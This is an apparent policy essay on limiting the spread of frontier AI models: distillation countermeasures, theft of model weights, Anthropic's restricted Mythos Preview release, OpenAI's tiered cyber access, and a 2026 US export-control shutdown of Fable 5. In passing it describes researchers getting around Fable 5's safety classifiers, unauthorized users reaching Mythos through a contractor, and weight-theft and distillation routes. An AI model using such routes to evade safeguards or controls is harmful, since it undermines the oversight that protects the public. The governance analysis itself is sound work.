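A distiller has to keep collecting new answers to keep up with Claude, because answers from last year's model contain little of what the latest one can do. Anthropic can therefore protect a new model even after failing to protect the old one. In February Anthropic said it had built systems to detect distillation, shared information with other companies and tightened checks on the types of account that distillers had often used. These measures did not prevent the Alibaba campaign, which began two months later and was nearly twice as large as the three earlier ones combined.

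Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards in October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes one that prevents users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract Claude's reasoning.

The best evidence that such measures can work is The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. A person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had contributed to the delay. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule on renting chips abroad could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

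The safeguards therefore explain at most the one or two months of delay from November to the end of December, and the chip rule explains any delay beyond that. This conclusion rests on one anonymous source and concerns one model. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on November 23, which it says matches models three or four times its size. Still, a month or two is a substantial addition to a lag of four to seven months, and a company caused it by changing its own product.

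Uren predicted in July that the gray market would adapt to anything short of an outright ban, because so many people pay for access. Uren is probably right about access, but a distiller needs a large volume of useful answers, and a safeguard can make those answers less valuable without shutting out every unauthorized user.

As one safeguard, the three agencies suggested that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer wrongly suspected of distillation would get worse answers and have no way to find out. A programmer, for example, might use those answers to build faulty software. If the company closed the account instead, the customer would at least know something was wrong and could complain.

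The government has mostly left companies to counter distillation themselves. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that on April 22 a House committee advanced a bill to list companies responsible for distillation and authorize sanctions against them. The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memo accusing mainly Chinese actors of industrial-scale distillation. The memo proposed measures such as sharing information and exploring ways to hold the distillers accountable, which Uren dismissed as a commitment to do very little.

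In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had been about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. By mid-October it had still not blacklisted any company over distillation, so it is unclear whether sanctions would have worked.

Kratsios also ruled out a broader response, saying in July that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). A rule against unauthorized distillation would therefore have to distinguish it from legitimate distillation, which most of the industry uses every day.

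### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, including abilities the owner's safeguards kept from users. Distillation produces only an approximation. In April, Kratsios wrote that distilled copies do not match the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

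The usual framework for protecting model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report by the research organization RAND. It describes 38 ways to steal a model, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware, and sets out five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
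| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Nevo and colleagues thought level 5 would take years to reach and would probably require help from national security agencies. Developers have promised less. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted security measures meant to stop criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. The measures were not meant to stop employees with privileged access to its systems or the most sophisticated state attackers, so they fell short of level 4 and did not fully cover the insiders in level 3. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels and recommended roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with biological or cyber attacks, and level 4 only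 for models that could fully automate AI research.

One of Anthropic's security measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Companies don't publish the sizes of their closed models, but an open model with three trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up about three terabytes at one byte per parameter. If an intruder could send out only one megabyte per second, copying a model of that size would take about 35 days, which gives the company time to notice. The limit doesn't stop someone who can carry the weights out on a storage drive.

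In the best-known leaks, the weights came from people who were allowed to have them. Meta shared its first Llama model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024, an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked an early version of one of Mistral's models. Every cloud provider or partner that holds a model's weights is another place they can leak from.

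The scale of the distillation campaigns is indirect evidence that Chinese developers have not stolen the best American weights. If Alibaba had a copy of the newest Claude model, it could have run it on its own servers and would not have needed 25,000 accounts to query Anthropic's. A Chinese intelligence agency could still have stolen the weights and kept them to itself, or someone could have stolen an older model.

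How much a theft weakens control depends on who steals the weights and what they do with them. A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it secret, since publishing it would reveal the theft and give the same abilities to its rivals and to terrorists. If it does keep the model secret, control has failed only against that state. If an idealistic employee or a criminal group publishes the weights, control of that model ends for good, because one public copy can serve everyone.

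Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate how ready various controls are for use. They give weight security a medium rating because it still takes significant effort to implement. They give a low rating to making models run only on particular hardware, which would make a stolen model of little use to a thief without that hardware, because nobody has built a working prototype. For now, a stolen model can run on any sufficiently large set of suitable chips.

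The US government has begun to treat theft as a national security problem. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* describes a presidential memo that directs defense and intelligence officials to work with "willing private-sector companies" to develop protections against theft and copying. That could give developers the help they would need to reach level 5, but participation is voluntary.

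Weight security matters most for models that a company has not released. Withholding a model prevents outsiders from distilling it, because they cannot query it, but they could still steal its weights from the company's servers. The Cipher Brief warns that stolen internal models could help Chinese hackers find unknown software flaws and speed up China's AI research.

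## Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because it was so good at breaking into software. The company offered it only to selected organizations, for defensive use under a program called Project Glasswing. No law required this restriction, so it was nonproliferation by a single company. The case shows how much time such a decision can give defenders and how they use it.

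### What the model could do

According to Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws unknown to the developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine.

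AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that an early version was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. In May AISI tested a newer version, which completed the network attack in six of ten attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, adds that the newer version was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Neither simulation had defenders.

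Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means writing code that uses the flaw to do something forbidden. The version that Glasswing partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploitation, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The partners found far more than before, but they also had a lot of free computing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several other AI scanners. Of the five problems Mythos Preview reported to them, only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor.

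An attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender mainly needs to know where the flaw is, although an exploit helps to prove that the flaw is real. If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic was withholding an ability that is more useful to attackers than to the defenders who went without it.

### Who received it and on what terms

Anthropic's eleven launch partners were Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to look for weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage,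 after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, each of which had to meet security requirements first (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also limited the later Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 to vetted organizations, and the US government temporarily suspended access to Mythos 5 in June.

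The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group from a private online channel accessed the model through a contractor's systems on the day of the announcement. One member worked for the contractor, and the group figured out where the model was hosted. According to Fortune (2026), which cites Bloomberg, the group was still using the model more than two weeks later, though not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign of damage to its core systems.

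If a few hobbyists could get in that quickly, a foreign intelligence service might have done so too. But the hobbyists were using the model on someone else's servers, so Anthropic could still monitor such users and cut off their access, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights.

### OpenAI's trusted access

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI widened Trusted Access for Cyber, a program it had started in February. OpenAI invited people to apply, whereas Anthropic had picked its partners. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of security teams once they had proved their identity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it did not think it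 "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access the scheme had by May. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards. Verified defenders got a version that would, for example, write an exploit for a published flaw so they could test their own fixes. A small group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which would also attack a live system the user had permission to test. OpenAI required these users to protect their accounts against phishing and kept monitoring them for misuse.

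The levels make a large difference to what a user can get. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own test, its next specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95 percent of requests such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits. The ordinary version of GPT-5.6 completed 1.5 percent, and the version for the broader group of verified defenders completed 2 percent. So most people OpenAI had verified still could not use its models for this kind of work.

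The Hacker News lists Accenture, Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, IBM and Palo Alto Networks among the partners for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Three of these were also on Anthropic's launch list. Anthropic meanwhile moved toward OpenAI's approach. In October it opened three levels of access that security teams could apply for, and transferred the Glasswing members to one of them. The two companies started from different principles but ended up with similar systems, in which many defenders can get some help and a few large firms get the most dangerous abilities.

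### Finding flaws and fixing them

By May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's second *Project Glasswing* post (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and one release from Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual. Epoch AI also found a surge in public records, where serious vulnerabilities for 21 notable organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May.

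Patching went much more slowly for open-source software. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself. Outside security firms reproduced many of the suspected flaws before Anthropic reported them to the projects' maintainers. It reported others unchecked, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Many maintainers were volunteers already dealing with a flood of worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched 75 of them.

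Anthropic says that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slow cases. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's public dashboard as listing 1,596 reported flaws of all severities on May 22. By November 2, the dashboard listed 629 patches for all flaws reported up to then (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all those patches were for flaws reported by May 22, about 60 percent of the flaws reported by that date would still have had no known fix more than five months later. Some of the reports were false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the true share of flaws left unfixed is somewhat lower.

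Reporting also fell behind. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports from this process. It blames a lack of capacity, though some of the confirmed flaws were duplicates or flaws maintainers were unlikely to fix. It sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without the outside check.

AI does not yet remove this bottleneck. The Hacker News cites tests by the security company 1Password, which asked models including Claude Opus 4.8 to write patches. Only 26 percent of the patches fixed the flaw without changing how the program behaved. Another 20 percent fixed it but changed the behavior, and 54 percent left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both. A person who knows the software therefore has to check each patch. Aspen Digital also concludes that the new models sped up finding flaws but not fixing them.

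Companies that repair their own code are much faster than open-source maintainers. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers patched in the whole program up to November. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies being able to change their own code without waiting for a volunteer. The customers' results also mean that a good deal of hardening was possible without Mythos Preview.

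Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in free use of the model as in donations to open-source security organizations. Partners could use the model to write patches, but the free usage did not pay for maintainers' time, which was the bottleneck.

### The organizations left out

Critics object that restricted release helps those who need help least. Apple, Google and Microsoft already had some of the best security teams in the world. Power, water, health care and communications were poorly represented until the program expanded in June, eight weeks after launch, and even then it had only about 200 members. Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

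The usual reply is that small organizations run software written by large ones. A rural hospital gains more when Microsoft repairs Windows than it would from a model that nobody on its staff has time to use. This is a good reason to start with the big suppliers. But the hospital benefits only when it installs the patch, and a published patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so an organization that updates slowly may be worse off for a while. The reply also does not cover software that a small utility wrote for itself, or equipment whose maker has gone out of business.

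A second objection is that Anthropic had the power to decide which companies could examine their systems with the best tool available. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such large cybersecurity projects. Until then, a firm that Anthropic leaves out can only apply to Anthropic or to one of its competitors. OpenAI's published criteria make the decision less arbitrary for most applicants, though OpenAI still chooses who gets its most permissive model.

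The secrecy makes all this harder to judge. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) calls the program a fantastic PR move, notes that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason not to describe a flaw before somebody fixes it. For each open-source finding, it publishes a hash (a code computed from the text) so that outsiders can later check that nobody altered the record. The hashes don't help verify the 10,000 flaws that partners found in their own software.

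Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the open-source record in early September for the security company VulnCheck. Of the flaws that maintainers had also rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that severe. In 18 cases, someone had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. The dashboard showed 421 patches, but the detailed ledger behind it showed 202. Slow updating may explain part of the difference.

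### Months gained and flaws fixed

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public around April 23, 16 days after the Glasswing announcement. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps it has seen. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 was close to the early version of Mythos Preview, but that the version partners used was much better at building exploits. By mid-July, according to SC Media UK, GPT-5.6 had surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on Chrome. By that measure, Mythos Preview's lead over other closed models lasted a little more than three months.

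An ordinary criminal would still have had to get around OpenAI's safeguards on GPT-5.6 or wait for an open-weight model. In late June, Uren prematurely suggested in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) that the wait was practically over. The best open-weight model that month was roughly level with Opus 4.6, and Kimi K3 in July was still well behind, although UK AISI and CAISI noted that four publicly released closed models had by then completed the corporate network attack.

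If GLM-5.3 was as close to Mythos Preview as Anthropic's own researchers judged, defenders had between four and five months before its weights came out in late August. They had longer if GLM-5.3 had not caught up, which Epoch AI's October index leaves possible. Kimi K3.1 Pro's high general scores in November do not settle whether it had matched Mythos Preview by December, because Kimi K3 had also scored well in general but badly on exploits. In June, Anthropic had predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. If its researchers were right about GLM-5.3, one company published the weights of such a model less than three months after that prediction.

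The restriction accounts for only part of this wait. Anthropic would have kept the weights private in any case, so Z.ai would have had to build its own model even if Mythos Preview had been generally available. The restriction added protection against customers who might have defeated the safeguards, which Anthropic considered too weak, and against competitors who might have trained on the model's answers. It is unknown how much either group would have shortened the wait.

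Garrity's check came within about two weeks of GLM-5.3's release, so it shows fairly well how far open-source repairs had progressed by then. The number of reports for that date is estimated from Garrity's percentages, and the November row includes flaws found by other Claude models.

| Date (2026) | Suspected flaws | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Share of reports patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
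| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Early September | 26,153 | about 2,560 | 421 (202 in the ledger) | 16% (8%) |
| November 2 | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

In the four to five months before a comparable open-weight model appeared, maintainers patched between 8 and 16 percent of the open-source flaws reported to them, and less than 2 percent of those the models had flagged. Anthropic has not published how many flaws its partners fixed in their own products, where the work probably went faster. Its dashboard does not show how many users had installed the patches, so the share of computers that became safer in that time is unknown.

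## The June 2026 export license for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily. Two months later, the US government restricted the company's two newest models through export controls, the same laws it uses to limit chip sales to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that officials had never enforced these laws to control access to an AI model.

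### From the executive order to the shutdown

On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerned hardening computer systems against attack. Trump told federal agencies to form a clearinghouse that would find software flaws and coordinate patches, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

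The order also created a light form of control. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a model with other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. Trump added that nothing in these provisions authorized mandatory licensing of new models. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) points out that the order did not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department center that had been testing models since the Biden administration.

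On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to members of Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything harmful.

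The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Anthropic now needed a license before it could let any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model in the United States or elsewhere. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about what had gone wrong. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had told the government that its researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software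 and fix its flaws. It also said the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes the tests it ran over the next two weeks. Fable 5 had found several vulnerabilities for the Amazon researchers and had written code to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government published no evidence against it. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

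On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 but kept the controls on Fable 5. The government withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Its new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before the first letter and was then unavailable for about 18.

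### Why lawyers doubted the legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that a particular export needs a license. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce sends such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national.

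Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm accepts that the models' hacking capabilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about those services, but found no precedent for applying the regulation to people of every nationality, whatever their purpose.

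More fundamentally, lawyers questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export so long as the user received no technology or source code. Companies had relied on those opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access, and the House had little reason to pass it if Commerce already had that power.

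The rules cover "deemed exports", in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology to a foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that an ordinary user of Fable 5 receives no controlled technology. The user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

Commerce could reply that access is equivalent to release because competitors can distill the model. The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run. An engineer can laboriously work backward from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes object code. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation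 should make access to a model one.

Rozenshtein considers a different theory, in which some of the model's answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use a controlled item, such as hacking software. This theory would justify requiring a license for dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which was in dispute. A control on the weights alone would have had the strongest legal basis, but because the weights never left Anthropic's servers, it would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

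No court has settled the question. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to cancel the order. Legion had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented it. Anthropic complied without suing over the letter, so Commerce could use the same theory again. When Commerce acted against rented chips in November, it took a safer approach by requiring a license to sell the hardware to the data center.

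### What 18 days without Fable 5 achieved

The episode shows that a government is technically able to have a hosted model withdrawn from hundreds of millions of people in an evening, which it could not do to a model with published weights.

The Commerce Department wanted to exclude only foreigners but immediately shut out every American too, so the episode does not show that targeted licensing works. With more warning, Anthropic could perhaps have checked passports, as banks do, though this would have reduced its users' privacy. Some foreigners would still have gotten through. Resellers were already running tens of thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts for Chinese developers, and they would have had a strong incentive to obtain false American identities.

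Attackers probably lost little. If Anthropic's tests are right, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could both provide the help that Amazon's researchers had extracted. The letter did not apply to either model, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Defenders lost more, because members of Project Glasswing went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access for many of its partners, including the foreign ones. They could use Mythos Preview instead, which the letter did not cover.

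The letter did influence one competitor. On June 26 OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but limited it to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called the limit "bad news" and said the government had requested it. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Officials had delayed the broad launch of a second company's model by almost two weeks without sending the company any publicly known letter.

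### The voluntary review

The agencies finished the framework for voluntary review by their August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. In August several senators asked the administration which laws it meant to rely on for restricting models, which officials would decide, and whether it would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

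Public information about the framework comes mostly from unnamed people familiar with it. Officials discussed it with AI companies at the White House on August 4. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that the framework calls for testing before release only if a model is American, closed and among the best at hacking. It probably covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might be exempt. Companies may decline, but executives told the Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later raised a safety concern.

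The Center for American Progress, a think tank that frequently criticizes Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the program is voluntary in name only. It notes that the president disclaimed licensing on June 2, Commerce imposed a license on June 12, and by the end of the month OpenAI was holding back a model until officials were satisfied.

The charge is largely right about how the system works. OpenAI waited for permission, as it would under a licensing system, and it had just seen what happened to a competitor. But an ordinary license comes with published criteria, a decision deadline and a right of appeal. A developer under the secret framework bears most of the burden of a license without these protections. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the secrecy favors the large companies that have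 read the rules. A coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the rules.

### The exemption for open weights

American open-weight models are exempt from the review, regardless of their capabilities. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the same exemption the day after the meeting. The Journal describes it as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation.

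The framework exempts open-weight models, the ones for which a review before release would do the most to control misuse. Officials can have a closed model switched off after release, as they did with Fable 5, but they cannot recall published weights.

The exemption may make little difference for now. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed the frontier by almost six months when it came out in December, so a review limited to state-of-the-art models would have missed it anyway. The exemption matters more if the aim is to control a fixed capability, such as the ability to build complete attacks that alarmed Anthropic in April. An American company could publish a model with that ability, and the framework would not require a test.

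### Bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a law on any of this. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for mandatory government testing at the Department of Energy. The main House bill of 2026 was the *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July.

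Their July text would license inspectors instead of models. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million would have to register, publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. Those with more than $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue would also have to hire a verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, that would report at least every six months. An inspector who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* explains that the secretary could then order the developer to suspend or restrict the model, even for use inside the company. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,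 or $1 billion of damage.

The July text has no general exemption for open weights, and it treats publishing a model's weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment. But it lets officials raise the computing threshold and not lower it. As training gets more efficient, the bill would therefore miss more and more models with today's dangerous capabilities, as the EU's threshold does.

By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Stronger proposals followed, and on December 4 *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

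| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce sets safety standards and can block a release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

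Only the MONITOR Act is a licensing law in the strict sense. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, and it is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Most of the SAFE AI Act's provisions would take effect 18 months after passage. If open-weight models continue to trail the best models in hacking by as much as they have recently, they would match the best models available at passage about a year before most of the act's provisions took effect.

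Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January. Meanwhile, Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model, but they must notify the European Commission within two weeks if the model crosses the threshold for systemic risk. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce this and the developer's other duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.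 The maximum for a company with revenue of €10 billion is €300 million. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, so even at the maximum rate, a single violation would have to last about a year to cost as much.

The Commission could therefore have done in Europe roughly what Commerce did to Fable 5, but under a published law and subject to review by the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Act also covers open-weight models, including those that Chinese companies offer in Europe. It exempts developers of open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model poses a systemic risk. But a recall order for published weights would remove them only from websites and cloud services that obey it.

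### For and against a statutory license

Many critics of the June letter do not object to the government having the power to restrict models. Anthropic wrote on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power days earlier. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. These critics argue that officials are already deciding which models Americans may use, so Congress should at least tell them how. Just Security similarly argues that Commerce may have only private letters to single companies to work with unless the government considers broader safety rules.

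A statute could also require developers to get a license before they release a model. Commerce acted three days after Fable 5 went on sale, when customers had already begun to build on it. With a licensing requirement, the debate over whether to restrict a model would take place before its release. That is convenient for a hosted model but essential for an open-weight one, because released weights can't be recalled.

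Opponents doubt that the government could run such a system well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if it missed its deadline. The effectiveness of this rule would depend on CAISI's capacity to finish evaluations on time. Without a deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a useful model for months. If Chinese developers keep to their own schedule whatever American companies do, a 30-day hold on a closed model would take from defenders between a seventh and a quarter of the four to seven months they have before an open equivalent appears. Developers could avoid much of that delay by starting the review while they finish the model.

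Licensing also invites favoritism. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. These facts don't prove a political motive, but one can't be ruled out when the order is secret and applies to one company. The Center for American Progress describes a scenario in which an administration gives its own party early access to a new model before an election. Courts and published criteria would make such abuse harder, but officials could still ask for favors informally, and a company that needs a license every few months has good reason to stay on friendly terms. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that nonproliferation would escalate into licensing. The events of June make that prediction more credible, because the government went from a disclaimer to a license requirement in ten days, though it dropped the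 requirement 18 days later.

The hardest objection concerns open weights, where a license would matter most. Besides the free-speech problem, an American license would bind American developers, who do not currently determine what the public can download. Moonshot's stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public when Amazon published Ergo, so refusing Amazon permission would not have delayed public access to that level of general ability. An American license could delay access if China began refusing licenses for its own strongest models, which its draft export controls might allow, or if an American company took the lead in open weights.

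## Encryption export controls in the 1990s

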